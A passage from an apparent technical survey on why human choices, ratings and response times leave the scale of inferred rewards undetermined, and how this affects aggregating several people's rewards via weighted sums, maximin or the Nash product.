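| Equal attention, no defaults | 3, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
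| Unequal attention, no defaults | 3, 2.9, 0 | 20, 0.34, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Equal attention, strong defaults | 0, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 6 |

In the third account, the diner would prefer the sandwich on reflection but habitually orders from the top of the menu. The answers determine every ratio between reward gaps if all questions share one unknown β, but not if each question has its own. In that case, noisy answers reveal no more than noise-free ones. More answers to the same questions would only make the estimates of the log-odds more precise.

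Comparisons can sometimes reveal unequal attention. If people pay equal attention to every comparison and have no defaults, the log-odds of preferring A to C equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C. In one of Xing's examples, options A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People prefer A to B and A to C 60 per cent of the time, but B to C 88 per cent of the time. The log-odds of preferring A to C are therefore about 0.4, when equal attention would make them about 2.4. The majority prefers the higher-reward option in every pair, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model ranks B above A.

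Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of two AI models. No single set of scores could explain 4.2 per cent of the total squared size of the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations with sampling noise alone. Only 0.8 per cent of the simulations produced as large a share. The excess is small, and Xing cautions that pooling votes from different people and prompts could also cause it. Consistent log-odds would not prove that attention was equal either, since the diner's answers are consistent under all three accounts.

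### Ratings

If people could report the return of each whole journey in the analyst's unit, the scale would be known. Skalse and colleagues showed that the only things still unknown would be shaping with a potential of zero in every starting state and the rewards of unreachable steps. But someone who rates journeys from 0 to 100 has to decide what deserves 100, so their ratings may not be in the analyst's unit.

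Even coarse ratings can supply a unit. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a version of Thurstone's model in which each response has a mean reward r and its own spread s. Multiplying all the means and spreads by the same number changes no comparison. They remove this freedom with two yes-or-no labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂. The share of positive labels shows how many spreads the mean lies above each threshold. If these numbers are z₁ and z₂, then

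s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

Suppose a response passes the lower threshold 84 per cent of the time and the upper one 50 per cent, so z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0. With thresholds at 0 and 1, the mean and the spread are both 1. With thresholds at 0 and 10, they are both 10. So the unit is the distance between the thresholds, which Fang and colleagues set in practice from the distribution of scores given by another reward model or a judge. Two people supplying labels might place "acceptable" and "good" different distances apart.

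Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tackles differences between raters directly. The data come from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from 75 countries scored the responses of language models from 0 to 100. Some raters compress this scale, some stretch it, and some give higher scores overall. Raj first trained one reward model on everyone's preferences, then related its output r to the scores of each rater j with a straight line:

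score = aⱼ·r + bⱼ + error.

The slope aⱼ is how many points the rater's score rises per unit of model reward r, and the offset bⱼ is the score they give when r is zero. Many raters gave too few scores to fit a reliable line, so PEBS moves each rater's slope and offset towards the average. It gives each rater's own estimate a weight of τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance of the true values between raters and V is the sampling variance of that rater's estimate. A rater with few scores has a large V, so their estimates end up close to the average.

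Raj tested the method on held-out scores from 1,394 raters:

| Method | Typical error in points (root mean square) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One line for all raters | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines moved towards the average (PEBS) | 23.33 | −8.58% |

On PluriHarms, a collection of harmfulness ratings, the error fell by 9.66 per cent. But in a test on coherence scores, the method made predictions much worse with two of four other base models. On PRISM, most of the gain came from the offsets. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46 per cent, while adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74 per cent. The share of pairs that the model ordered correctly stayed at 68.34 per cent, because a line with a positive slope preserves a rater's order.

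These results show that PEBS predicts a rater's scores better, but they do not show who cares more. Suppose the shared model gives two responses rewards of 1 and 3. Ana scores them 40 and 80, and Ben scores them 55 and 65, so Ana's slope is 20 and Ben's is 5. If Ben saves extreme scores for extreme cases, he may care about the difference as much as Ana does. If they use points in the same way, he cares a quarter as much. The slope combines how strongly a rater feels with how they use the scale, much as log-odds combine reward with β.

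Dividing each person's scores by their slope gives both Ana and Ben a gap of 2, which hides the difference if Ana does care more, while the original gaps of 40 and 10 suggest a difference even if they care equally. Ben's slope might also be low because his tastes differ from those represented in the shared model, so he would seem indifferent to responses he judges by other standards. Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes on PRISM to differences in what raters value, and little of it to noise in their ratings.

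### What each kind of data leaves free

The table below assumes unlimited data from one person in one environment and a correct model of their behaviour or answers. A shift adds the same constant to the return of every whole journey. A monotone change replaces R with m(R), where m is an increasing function that keeps zero at zero and is not just a change of scale. "Equal at starts" means that the potential must have the same value in every starting state. The table omits steps that can't occur or that the person can't reach. Changes that preserve the expected reward of each action also can't be detected from behaviour. If attention varies in an unknown way between questions, noisy comparisons determine no more about the reward than noise-free ones, and unknown defaults leave even the order undetermined.

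| Data | Shift | Shaping | Scale | Monotone change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Free | Free | Free | Not in general, but the size of each loss is free |
| Noisy behaviour, β known | Free | Free | Fixed | Fixed |
| Noisy behaviour, β unknown | Free | Free | Free | Fixed |
| Lotteries over whole journeys | Free | Free if equal at starts | Free | Fixed |
| Noisy comparisons of whole journeys, β known | Free | Free if equal at starts | Fixed | Fixed |
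| Noisy comparisons of whole journeys, β unknown | Free | Free if equal at starts | Free | Fixed |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments, β known | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments, β unknown | Fixed | Fixed | Free | Fixed |
| Noise-free comparisons of whole journeys | Free | Free if equal at starts | Free | Free in some environments |
| Noise-free comparisons of fragments | Fixed | Fixed | Free | Free in some environments |
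| Exact returns of whole journeys | Fixed | Free if zero at starts | Fixed | Fixed |
| Ratings of whole journeys, slope and offset unknown | Free | Free if equal at starts | Free | Fixed |

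## Extra information that could separate scale from noise

In the table above, only noisy choices with a known β and exact reports of returns determine the scale of a reward. Researchers have looked for other evidence that could supply β or replace it, such as tasks with known rewards, response times, and choices that affect other people. Such evidence might determine the scale of a person's reward, or only the ratio between that person's scales in two situations. With only the ratio, we can compare Ana's preference between X and Y with her preference between two jobs, but not with Ben's preference between X and Y.

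### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Every model so far has assumed a rule for how people turn rewards into choices, such as the Boltzmann formula. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer without assuming one. They call the unknown rule a planner, a function p that takes a reward R and gives a policy p(R). The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy perfectly and tries to work out both p and R.

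Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every reward is compatible with every policy. The proof is short, because one possible planner produces the observed policy regardless of the reward. The diner who always orders soup may want soup, or may order it out of habit without caring what they eat. They may also hate soup and always pick the dish they like least.

This last possibility generalizes to any planner p. Define the reversed planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so a person with the reversed planner and the reversed reward behaves exactly like the original person. In the Boltzmann formula, this means replacing β with −β and R with −R, which leaves βR unchanged. If β could be negative, we could not even tell from noisy choices which of two options a person prefers.

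An assistant that infers the wrong planner and reward could do serious harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy the assistant follows, some reward compatible with the person's behaviour makes the assistant's loss at least half of the largest loss possible under any policy and reward.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. By this measure, some absurd explanations, such as a fixed habit combined with a reward of zero, are close to the simplest possible. They argued that a realistic account of human biases would need a longer program, because it would have to specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate,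 and why the effect seems weaker for wine.

This argument is the weakest part of the paper, which presents its conclusion as a conjecture. A realistic account could be long and still be the shortest way to produce behaviour as complicated as a human's. A similar argument would count against physics, because one could put the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and leave nothing for the laws to explain. But these objections don't address the case where the planner and reward are both reversed, since adding two minus signs hardly lengthens a program.

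Preferring simpler explanations does not identify the scale either. A planner that first halves every reward gives the same policy for 2R as p gives for R, and takes only a few more symbols to describe. The scale matters when an assistant has to weigh two people's rewards against each other. Armstrong and Mindermann call rescaling unproblematic because it preserves the order of a person's preferences, but that is enough only for an assistant that serves one person.

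They conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that humans must share such assumptions, since people often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes. Assuming that β is positive rules out the explanation that the diner hates soup, but determining the scale requires an assumption about how large β is.

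### Tasks with known rewards

If we know someone's reward, we can observe how they turn it into choices. In the calibration task in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tell a person which reward to maximise and find the β that makes the person's choices most probable. They then use this β to infer unknown rewards.

Suppose Ana and Ben play a game in which one option is worth 4 points more than the other. Ana picks the better option 88 per cent of the time and Ben 98 per cent, so their log-odds are 2 and 4. Dividing these by the 4-point gap gives a β of 0.5 per point for Ana and 1 per point for Ben. If each has the same β when choosing between X and Y, Ana's log-odds of 2 in that choice correspond to a gap of 4 points, and Ben's log-odds of 1 correspond to a gap of 1 point.

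To conclude that Ana's preference is four times as strong, we also have to assume that a point matters equally to both of them. Let w be the value a person places on a point, β₁ their inverse temperature in the game, and β₂ their inverse temperature when they choose between X and Y. The game reveals β₁w, and the other choice reveals β₂R, where R is the reward gap. Dividing the second by the first gives

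(β₂/β₁) × (R/w).

Even if β₁ and β₂ are equal, we learn only R/w, the gap in units of what a point is worth to that person. If a point matters a fifth as much to Ana as to Ben, her gap of 4 points equals only 0.8 of his points, and his preference is stronger. Calibration can therefore relate one person's scales in two situations, but not Ana's scale to Ben's.

Ghosal and colleagues tested their method on simulated people navigating a grid of coloured squares. They fitted β to 20 responses, five for each of four known rewards, and then inferred another reward from five further responses. When the simulated people made many mistakes, fitting β led to much better decisions than assuming β = 1, and did about as well as knowing the true value.

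Overestimating β was more harmful than underestimating it. If two options differ in reward by 2 and β is 1, a person picks the worse one 12 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumes β = 5 puts that probability at about 1 in 22,000, so seeing the choice even once will lead them to almost rule out the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring on the low side. That is sensible when a robot is inferring what one person wants, but it can distort a comparison between people if the analyst underestimates one person's β more than the other's.

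Whether β carries over to another task also depends on the kind of mistakes people make. When simulated people cared too little about the future, the fitted β was nearly the same for every reward. It varied more when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes, so a value fitted with one reward could be quite wrong for another. The kind of response matters too. In a study by Ghosal and colleagues with seven people, slippery controls made demonstrations difficult, but participants answered comparisons almost perfectly.

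In that study, each person responded under five assigned rewards, and the researchers fitted β on four of them to help infer the fifth. This tested whether β carries over between assigned rewards, but not whether it carries over to what people want for themselves. The researchers also scored the resulting decisions, which would be the same if every inferred reward were twice as large. They acknowledge that their method assumes they can "incept" a reward into someone's head. They suggest instead fitting β to choices made under an unknown reward by averaging over the possible rewards. The fitted β would then depend on how large the analyst expected the rewards to be.

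### Response times

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person choosing between X and Y gradually accumulates evidence. The evidence starts at zero and fluctuates randomly, with an average drift of v per second. The person chooses X if the evidence reaches an upper boundary b first, and Y if it reaches −b first. A stronger preference for X means a higher v, and a more cautious person has a higher b.

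Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the log-odds of choosing X are 2bv, where b is caution and v is drift, if the fluctuations have a standard size. Without response times, this is the Bradley–Terry model with caution in the role of β, so choices alone reveal only the product of caution and drift.

The average response time separates them. The evidence at the moment of decision is b or −b, and its average is b × tanh(bv), where tanh(bv) is the probability of choosing X minus the probability of choosing Y. Since evidence grows by v per second on average, this must equal v times the average response time. So

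average time = (b/v) × tanh(bv).

For Ben, v is the drift towards Y, his preferred option. The table shows what we would infer from his response time and from two possible response times for Ana:

| Person | Log-odds for preferred option | Average time | Caution b | Drift v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, if slow | 2 | 12.2 seconds | 4 | 0.25 |
| Ana, if fast | 2 | 3.0 seconds | 2 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 1 | 3.7 seconds | 2 | 0.25 |

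If Ana is slow, her drift is the same as Ben's, and she is more consistent only because she is more cautious. If she is fast, her drift is twice his.

These figures assume that Ana's evidence fluctuates as much as Ben's. If the size of the fluctuations is σ, the log-odds are 2bv/σ² and the average time is (b/v) × tanh(bv/σ²). Doubling b, v and σ together only changes the unit of evidence, so it changes nothing about the choices or their timing. Response times therefore reveal v/σ, the drift relative to the person's own noise.

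Drift depends on more than the reward gap. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the usual assumption that drift is the utility difference multiplied by a coefficient, so Ana's drift could be high because she cares a lot about the outcome or because she takes in information quickly. Response times also include time spent reading the options, so without a correction, slow readers will seem more cautious than they are.

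For one person, response times are an improvement on choices alone. If Ana's noise and coefficient stay the same, we can find the ratio between her reward gaps on a busy day and a quiet one, even if she is less cautious when busy. To compare her gaps with Ben's, we would have to assume that both people have the same coefficient and noise.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, asked what response times reveal under a much weaker assumption, that people choose faster when the options differ more in utility to them at that moment. Choice frequencies alone reveal no preference unless the analyst restricts the form of the noise. In one of their examples, someone chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. Their attitude to risk fluctuates, and they take the sure payment 60 per cent of the time. But when they favour the lottery, they often favour it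 strongly, so its average utility is slightly higher. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly infer that they prefer the sure payment.

Response times can prevent this mistake. Suppose we count only the choices a person makes within some time limit. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proved that if X is chosen at least as often as Y for every limit, then X's average utility is at least as high as Y's. In the example, the fastest choices would all be for the lottery, but most choices overall are for the sure payment. Neither option leads at every limit, so the test is inconclusive.

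With symmetric noise, response times can also show which of two utility gaps is larger. If the noise has the same distribution in every choice, we can use them to predict how often someone will choose X over Y from that person's choices between X and Z and between Y and Z. None of these results provides a unit of utility. If r(d) is the response time when the difference in utility is d, we can double all utilities and their noise and replace r(d) with r(d/2) without changing any choice or response time.

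Echenique and colleagues use response times to estimate the average preference of a group of anonymous people who each answer only once. Choices alone can be misleading. Suppose everyone has a boundary of b = 1, and 70 per cent have a drift of 0.5 towards X, while 30 per cent have a drift of 1.5 towards Y. X then gets 53 per cent of the choices, although the average drift is 0.1 towards Y. Their method gives more weight to fast choices, so that the weighted choices average out to the mean drift. It estimates b from the fastest responses, which depend mainly on the boundary.

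They describe the average drift as a utilitarian objective and say that response times determine the utility scale. This is true in their model, where everyone has the same boundary and the same noise, and drift equals the difference in utility. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) goes further and sets the boundaries at ±½ for everyone. If some people process information faster than others, both models will assign them stronger preferences.

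Echenique and colleagues also tested their response-time method on 13,793 choices between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They described the 98 participants' average preference by a weight on money and a weight on delay. With 5,000 choices, the method estimated the direction of these weights slightly better than a Bradley–Terry model did, with a cosine similarity to the target of about 0.998, against 0.994. Doubling both weights would not change their direction, so the test does not show whether the method recovers scale. The target was also estimated from choices alone, by averaging weights that were in units of each participant's own choice noise.

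### The scale parameter in economics

Economists who study choices call the inverse of the spread of unobserved shocks the scale parameter. In the multinomial logit model, the standard model of one-off choices, they set it to 1, as van der Laan and colleagues do. This leaves ratios such as the value of time unaffected, but not comparisons between groups of people. Suppose an economist fits the model separately to three groups of travellers:

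| Group | Fitted weight on a minute | Fitted weight on a pound | Value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.06 | 0.30 | £12 |
| Pensioners | 0.12 | 0.60 | £12 |
| Office workers | 0.12 | 0.30 | £24 |

Each fitted weight is the group's true weight divided by the spread of its shocks, which are influences the economist doesn't observe, such as heavy luggage. If the fitted weights on time and money are both twice as large for pensioners as for students, pensioners may care twice as much about both, or their shocks may have half the spread. Their choices fit both explanations equally well.

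Office workers value an hour at twice as much money as students do, so the two groups must have different tastes, but this doesn't tell us which taste differs. If a pound matters equally to both groups, office workers dislike each minute twice as much. If a minute matters equally, office workers care half as much about a pound, and their shocks have half the spread they have in the first case. Giving each traveller their own scale parameter doesn't help, since this is equivalent to letting all of that person's tastes be stronger or weaker together.

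The scale parameter is more useful when the same people make choices in two situations. If travellers answer a survey and also buy real tickets, an economist might reasonably assume that their tastes are the same in both. If the weights estimated from the survey are half as large as those estimated from ticket purchases, the shocks in the survey have twice the spread. This determines the ratio of the two scale parameters, but not the value of either one. The assumption of equal tastes is much harder to justify for two different groups of people.

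Some reward models for language models assume a shared reward anyway. Liu and colleagues describe a common approach that gives each annotator their own β but uses the same reward for everyone. If one annotator's log-odds are always twice another's, the model gives the first a β twice as large, which treats them as twice as reliable. It cannot represent them as caring twice as much, because the reward gaps are the same for everyone. Since Ana prefers X and Ben prefers Y, the model could fit both only by giving one of them a negative β, as if that person tended to choose the worse option.

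Liu and colleagues also note that an annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt but not others, and describe newer models in which β depends on the context. These models are more realistic but leave more of the scale undetermined. If each annotator can have one β for medical questions and another for poems, we can double all the reward gaps between medical answers and halve everyone's β for medical questions without changing any prediction.

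### Choices that affect other people

Someone who gives up their seat for another person reveals something about how they weigh that person's comfort against their own. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study when an observer can separate what people want for themselves from how much they care about others. They assume that each person maximises their own intrinsic reward plus an altruism level λ times the average intrinsic reward of the others in the group. For Ana and Ben, this gives

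R_A = r_A + λ_A r_B and R_B = r_B + λ_B r_A.

If λ is 0, the person is selfish. At 1, they value the other's reward as much as their own, and at −1 they want to harm the other as much as they want to benefit themselves.

Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that an observer can determine every λ exactly, and every intrinsic reward up to a constant, by seeing each person in two groups that lead to sufficiently different behaviour. In a single group, changes in the intrinsic rewards might hide a change in Ana's λ. This is much harder with two groups, because the same λ and intrinsic rewards must explain how Ana behaves with different companions. Adding a third person, Carla, provides enough groups, because the pairs Ana–Ben, Ana–Carla and Ben–Carla include everyone twice.

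In simulations with three players at a time, their best method had an average error in λ of 0.024, compared with 1 for random guessing. With data from only one group, the error was 0.352. They also simulated a kitchen where three slightly antisocial chefs worked in pairs, and the method learned enough about the chefs' intrinsic rewards from their behaviour to design a helpful AI partner. An earlier method that did not use several groups produced partners that did not help the chefs more when given a higher λ.

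The theorem assumes that everyone has the same β and that the observer knows it, which fixes the unit of each person's reward. Suppose Ana's β is 2 and Ben's is 1, but the analyst assumes 1 for both. The analyst will then estimate Ana's intrinsic rewards at twice their true size. To fit the pair's behaviour, the analyst must also double λ_A and halve λ_B, overestimating Ana's altruism and underestimating Ben's. Villin and Dimitrakakis's practical methods do not require a known β, but in their experiments all intrinsic rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the simulation again provides a common unit.

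Observing Carla could reveal the analyst's mistake. If Carla's β is 1, Ben will seem to care half as much about Ana as about Carla. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that each person has the same λ towards everyone, so under their assumption this difference would show that the unit for Ana's rewards was wrong. But if Ben might like Carla more, the analyst can't tell whether the unit is wrong. So with unknown βs, the ratio between Ana's and Carla's units depends on the assumption that Ben cares about them equally.

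These data show how the person making the choice judges the trade-off. Suppose Ana will stand on a train for up to 10 minutes so that Ben can sit for 20, while Ben will stand for only 5 minutes so that Ana can sit for 20. If a minute of sitting is worth the same to both, this behaviour is consistent with Ana being twice as altruistic as Ben, with λ_A = 0.5 and λ_B = 0.25. It is also consistent with both being equally altruistic, with a λ of about 0.35, if a minute of sitting is worth about 1.4 times as much to Ben as to Ana.

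Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that people know each other's intrinsic rewards. In practice, Ana might stand for only a short time because she underestimates how tired Ben is. A train company that used her choices to allocate seats would be relying on her beliefs about Ben's comfort as well as how much she likes him.

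## Adding up several people's rewards

Much of the research on inferring rewards concerns one person at a time, so it doesn't require the ratio between two people's reward scales. The scale of one person's reward matters only when someone weighs that reward against something else.

### When one person's scale matters

An analyst can infer only the product of β and the reward from noisy behaviour, so assuming the wrong β makes every reward wrong by the same factor. Skalse proves that, in both standard models of noisy behaviour, this is the only error guaranteed to preserve the ranking of all policies.

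Something similar is probably true of other noise models. Suppose behaviour changes continuously with the reward but doesn't depend on its scale. Then shrinking any reward towards zero leaves the behaviour unchanged, so by continuity the behaviour must be the same as under a reward of zero. This holds for every reward, so the behaviour can't depend on the reward at all. If behaviour in a continuous model does depend on the reward, it must therefore change with the scale of at least some rewards. Perfectly optimal behaviour doesn't depend on scale, but it isn't continuous, because an arbitrarily small advantage is enough to determine the choice.

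The scale of an inferred reward matters when a designer subtracts a penalty with a fixed coefficient from it. Suppose a robot infers that its owner values a shortcut at 10 and a detour at 7, and its designer subtracts 5 for breaking a vase on the shortcut. The shortcut is then worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the robot takes the detour. If we double the inferred reward, the shortcut is worth 20 − 5 = 15 and the detour 14, so the robot takes the shortcut and breaks the vase.

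The scale also matters when a designer adds an entropy term with a fixed weight, as in the maximum causal entropy policy. Developers of language models use a related term, which penalises the trained model for moving away from the original one. If the original model gives response y the probability π₀(y), the best trained policy is proportional to

π₀(y) exp(κR(y)),

where κ is a number that the developer chooses. Suppose κ is 5 and the original model produces two responses equally often. A reward gap of 0.2 raises the share of the better response to 73 per cent, and a gap of 1 raises it to 99.3 per cent. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that training can magnify errors that looked minor when the developer fitted the reward. With a single reward, a developer can correct for the wrong scale by adjusting κ until the results look right. With several people's rewards,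 no single κ can correct the ratios between them.

### A weighted sum

Someone who decides for n people might choose the policy with the highest

w₁c₁V₁ + w₂c₂V₂ + … + wₙcₙVₙ.

Here Vᵢ is the inferred value of the policy to person i, cᵢ converts that person's rewards into a common unit, and wᵢ is the weight that the decision-maker gives the person. The weights and conversion factors affect the choice only through their product, wᵢcᵢ. If the conversion factors are unknown, the weights have no definite meaning. A decision-maker who sets every wᵢ to 1 may intend to treat everyone equally, but could be giving one person's interests four times the weight of another's.

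Ana's log-odds in favour of X over Y are 2, and Ben's in favour of Y over X are 1. If both have a β of 1, X gives Ana 2 more reward than Y and gives Ben 1 less, so X has the higher total. If Ana's β is 4 and Ben's is 1, X gives Ana 0.5 more and Ben 1 less, so Y has the higher total. In general, X has the higher unweighted total exactly when Ana's β is less than twice Ben's.

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) raise the same objection to adding up rewards in a Markov decision process. They note that doubling one person's reward can change which policy maximises the sum, even though the doubling can't be inferred from that person's behaviour.

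Developers often avoid an explicit sum by fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that such a model can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for weighing people against each other. The number of questions each person answers takes the place of explicit weights. If Ana and Ben answer equally often, X wins 57 per cent of their pooled comparisons and gets the higher reward. If Ben answers twice as often as Ana, X wins 47 per cent, so Y gets the higher reward.

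### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for using a weighted sum. Suppose that each person's preferences between lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and so do the decision-maker's. Suppose also that the decision-maker is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone affected is. Then the decision-maker's utility must have the form

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + k,

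where uᵢ is the utility of person i and k is a constant.

The condition on indifference means that U can depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility, like the decision-maker's, is the average of its values for the two lotteries. A function that preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum plus a constant. The theorem also applies to policies, because each policy amounts to a lottery over courses of events.

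Harsanyi's conditions don't determine the weights. If we also require the decision-maker to favour any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, we can take all the weights to be positive, but their ratios remain free. Multiplying Ana's utilities by 4 and dividing her weight by 4 gives the same U. A decision-maker who picks X and one who picks Y can both meet the conditions. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes the comparison between people as entering through the weights.

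We can relate Celsius to Fahrenheit by putting both thermometers into the same ice water and then the same boiling water. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote in 1957 that for utilities we don't seem to have "any 'outside thing' which can be measured by both persons". *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) proposes a formal substitute, a transfer that raises everyone's utility by the same number, wherever they start. The paper claims only that a planner can justify treating utilities with such a common unit as if they were on one scale, not that they measure what people feel.

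They use this definition to respond to an old criticism of Harsanyi, that nothing justifies using von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities to measure how much people gain. If people's preferences are varied enough, these utilities and their normalised logarithms are essentially the only ones that can share a unit in this sense. The choice of unit is still open, and different units lead to Harsanyi's sum, relative utilitarianism (which gives everyone's utilities the same range), or the Nash product described below.

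### What comparisons between people allow

Harsanyi assumed that the decision-maker has preferences between lotteries. Kenneth Arrow had asked a more general question in 1951: can any rule combine people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking? Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, sets out Arrow's four conditions:

- The rule must work for every possible set of rankings.
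- The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so must the group.
- No single person may be a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions. For example, majority voting can produce a cycle in which majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

In 1970, Amartya Sen replaced the rankings with utilities and asked which changes to the utilities should leave the group's ranking the same. For instance, if we can't compare two people's units, doubling one person's utilities should not affect the group's ranking. The table lists the main possibilities and the rules that remain for each if we also require continuity and equal treatment of everyone. In the table, a and b are numbers that are the same for everyone, with a > 0, and a subscript i means the number can differ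 from person to person.

| What we can compare | Changes that must make no difference | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own levels | Any increasing function for each person | None |
| Each person's own differences | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ | None |
| Differences between people (unit comparability) | auᵢ + bᵢ | The sum |
| Levels between people | One increasing function for everyone | The utility at a fixed rank, such as that of the worst-off |
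| Differences and levels between people | auᵢ + b | The average, adjusted for inequality |

Rewards inferred from noisy behaviour with an unknown β, or from lotteries, belong in the second row at best. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) explains that Sen proved Arrow's impossibility still holds in that row, where utility is cardinal but can't be compared between people.

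Cardinal utilities contain much more information than rankings, but Arrow's second condition prevents the group from using it. If Ana has utilities of 3 for X and 1 for Y, we can turn them into any two numbers in the same order by choosing aᵢ and bᵢ. The same is true of Ben. So a rule that uses only the utilities of X and Y, and gives the same result after such changes, can depend only on who prefers which option. With a third option, the ratio between two of Ana's utility gaps would stay the same under these changes, but the second condition doesn't allow the rule to use that option when comparing X and Y. Asking Ana and Ben more questions about lotteries therefore doesn't solve the problem.

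If an analyst assumes that Ana and Ben have the same β, their utilities move to the third row. Under unit comparability, only weighted sums remain, and equal treatment makes the weights equal. If levels can be compared but differences cannot, the remaining rules are based on rank. If people with lower utility must also count at least as much as those with higher utility, the only remaining rule is maximin, which picks the option whose worst-off person has the highest utility.

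Even the last row has limits. In one of Roberts's examples, a society of two people considers utilities of (10, 10) and (8, 14) equally good. It must then also be indifferent between (10, 10) and (6, 18), because doubling every utility and subtracting 10 leaves (10, 10) unchanged and turns (8, 14) into (6, 18). The society therefore can't become more averse to inequality as the inequality grows.

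### The sum, maximin and the Nash product

The Nash product multiplies together each person's gain over a benchmark outcome, which avoids comparing units between people. Doubling Ana's rewards doubles the product for every option, so the best option stays the same. Hall and colleagues explain that we can use this rule without assuming that people's rewards are comparable if we relax Arrow's second condition and let the group's ranking of two options also depend on the benchmark.

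Suppose Ana and Ben can also choose a compromise, Z, and if they choose nothing, the outcome is N. Ana values X at 3, Z at 2, Y at 1 and N at 0. Ben values X at 1, Z at 1.6, Y at 2 and N at 0. The gap between X and Y is still 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben. The table shows which of X, Z and Y each rule selects when we change Ana's reward in ways that her behaviour can't reveal and leave Ben's alone.

| Ana's values for X, Z, Y and N | Sum | Maximin | Product of values | Product of gains over N |
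|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | X | Z | Z | Z |
| Divided by 4: 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | Y | X | Z | Z |
| Shaped: 8, 7, 6, 5 | X | Y | Y | Z |

In the last row, potential shaping has added 5 to each of Ana's values, since all four courses of events begin in the same state. This shift can't change which sum is largest, so comparing sums requires comparable units but not comparable levels. Maximin does require comparable levels, because it depends on who is worse off. After the shift, Ana looks better off than Ben whatever they choose, so maximin picks whatever is best for Ben. Dividing Ana's values by 4 also makes maximin unreliable, because it lowers her level relative to Ben's.

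The last two columns differ only in how they define zero. If the zero is a fixed number, shaping shifts Ana's values but not the zero. If it is the value of an outcome such as N, shaping shifts both by the same amount and the gain is unchanged. The Nash product needs no common unit, but each person's zero must therefore be the value of an actual outcome that starts from the same state. A fixed zero can also fail when rewards are minus the minutes of travel, because both people's values are negative and their product grows as both journeys get longer.

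*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) fits a separate reward for each group of people from comparisons, then looks for the policy with the highest Nash product, which multiplies the groups' values together. The method adds a constant to every reward to keep all the values positive. The researchers note that the constant cancels from every comparison, but that different constants may lead to different policies. For example, suppose one group values options A, B and C at 1, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 1. The product is 0.16 for B and zero for the others. If we add 1 to every value, the product is 1.96 for B and 2 for both A and C, so the compromise option, B, goes from the highest product to the lowest. More comparisons could not show which constant is right.

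Using an outcome as the benchmark removes this arbitrariness but requires a judgement about fairness. If Ana and Ben used a benchmark worth 0.9 to Ana and 0 to Ben, the products would be 2.1 for X, 1.76 for Z and 0.2 for Y. X would win because Ana now needs a higher reward for the same gain. If the benchmark is what happens when negotiations fail, someone who can make failure worse for the other person gets a better result.

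Hall and colleagues show how the choice of rule affects the decisions of a grid operator who must limit the output of people's solar panels. Suppose two households can supply 10 and 4 kilowatts, but the line can carry only 8. If each lost kilowatt reduces either household's reward by the same amount, every way of cutting 6 kilowatts gives the same sum. Maximin cuts 3 from each, leaving 7 and 1. Maximizing the Nash product, with no supply from either household as the benchmark, leaves 4 and 4.

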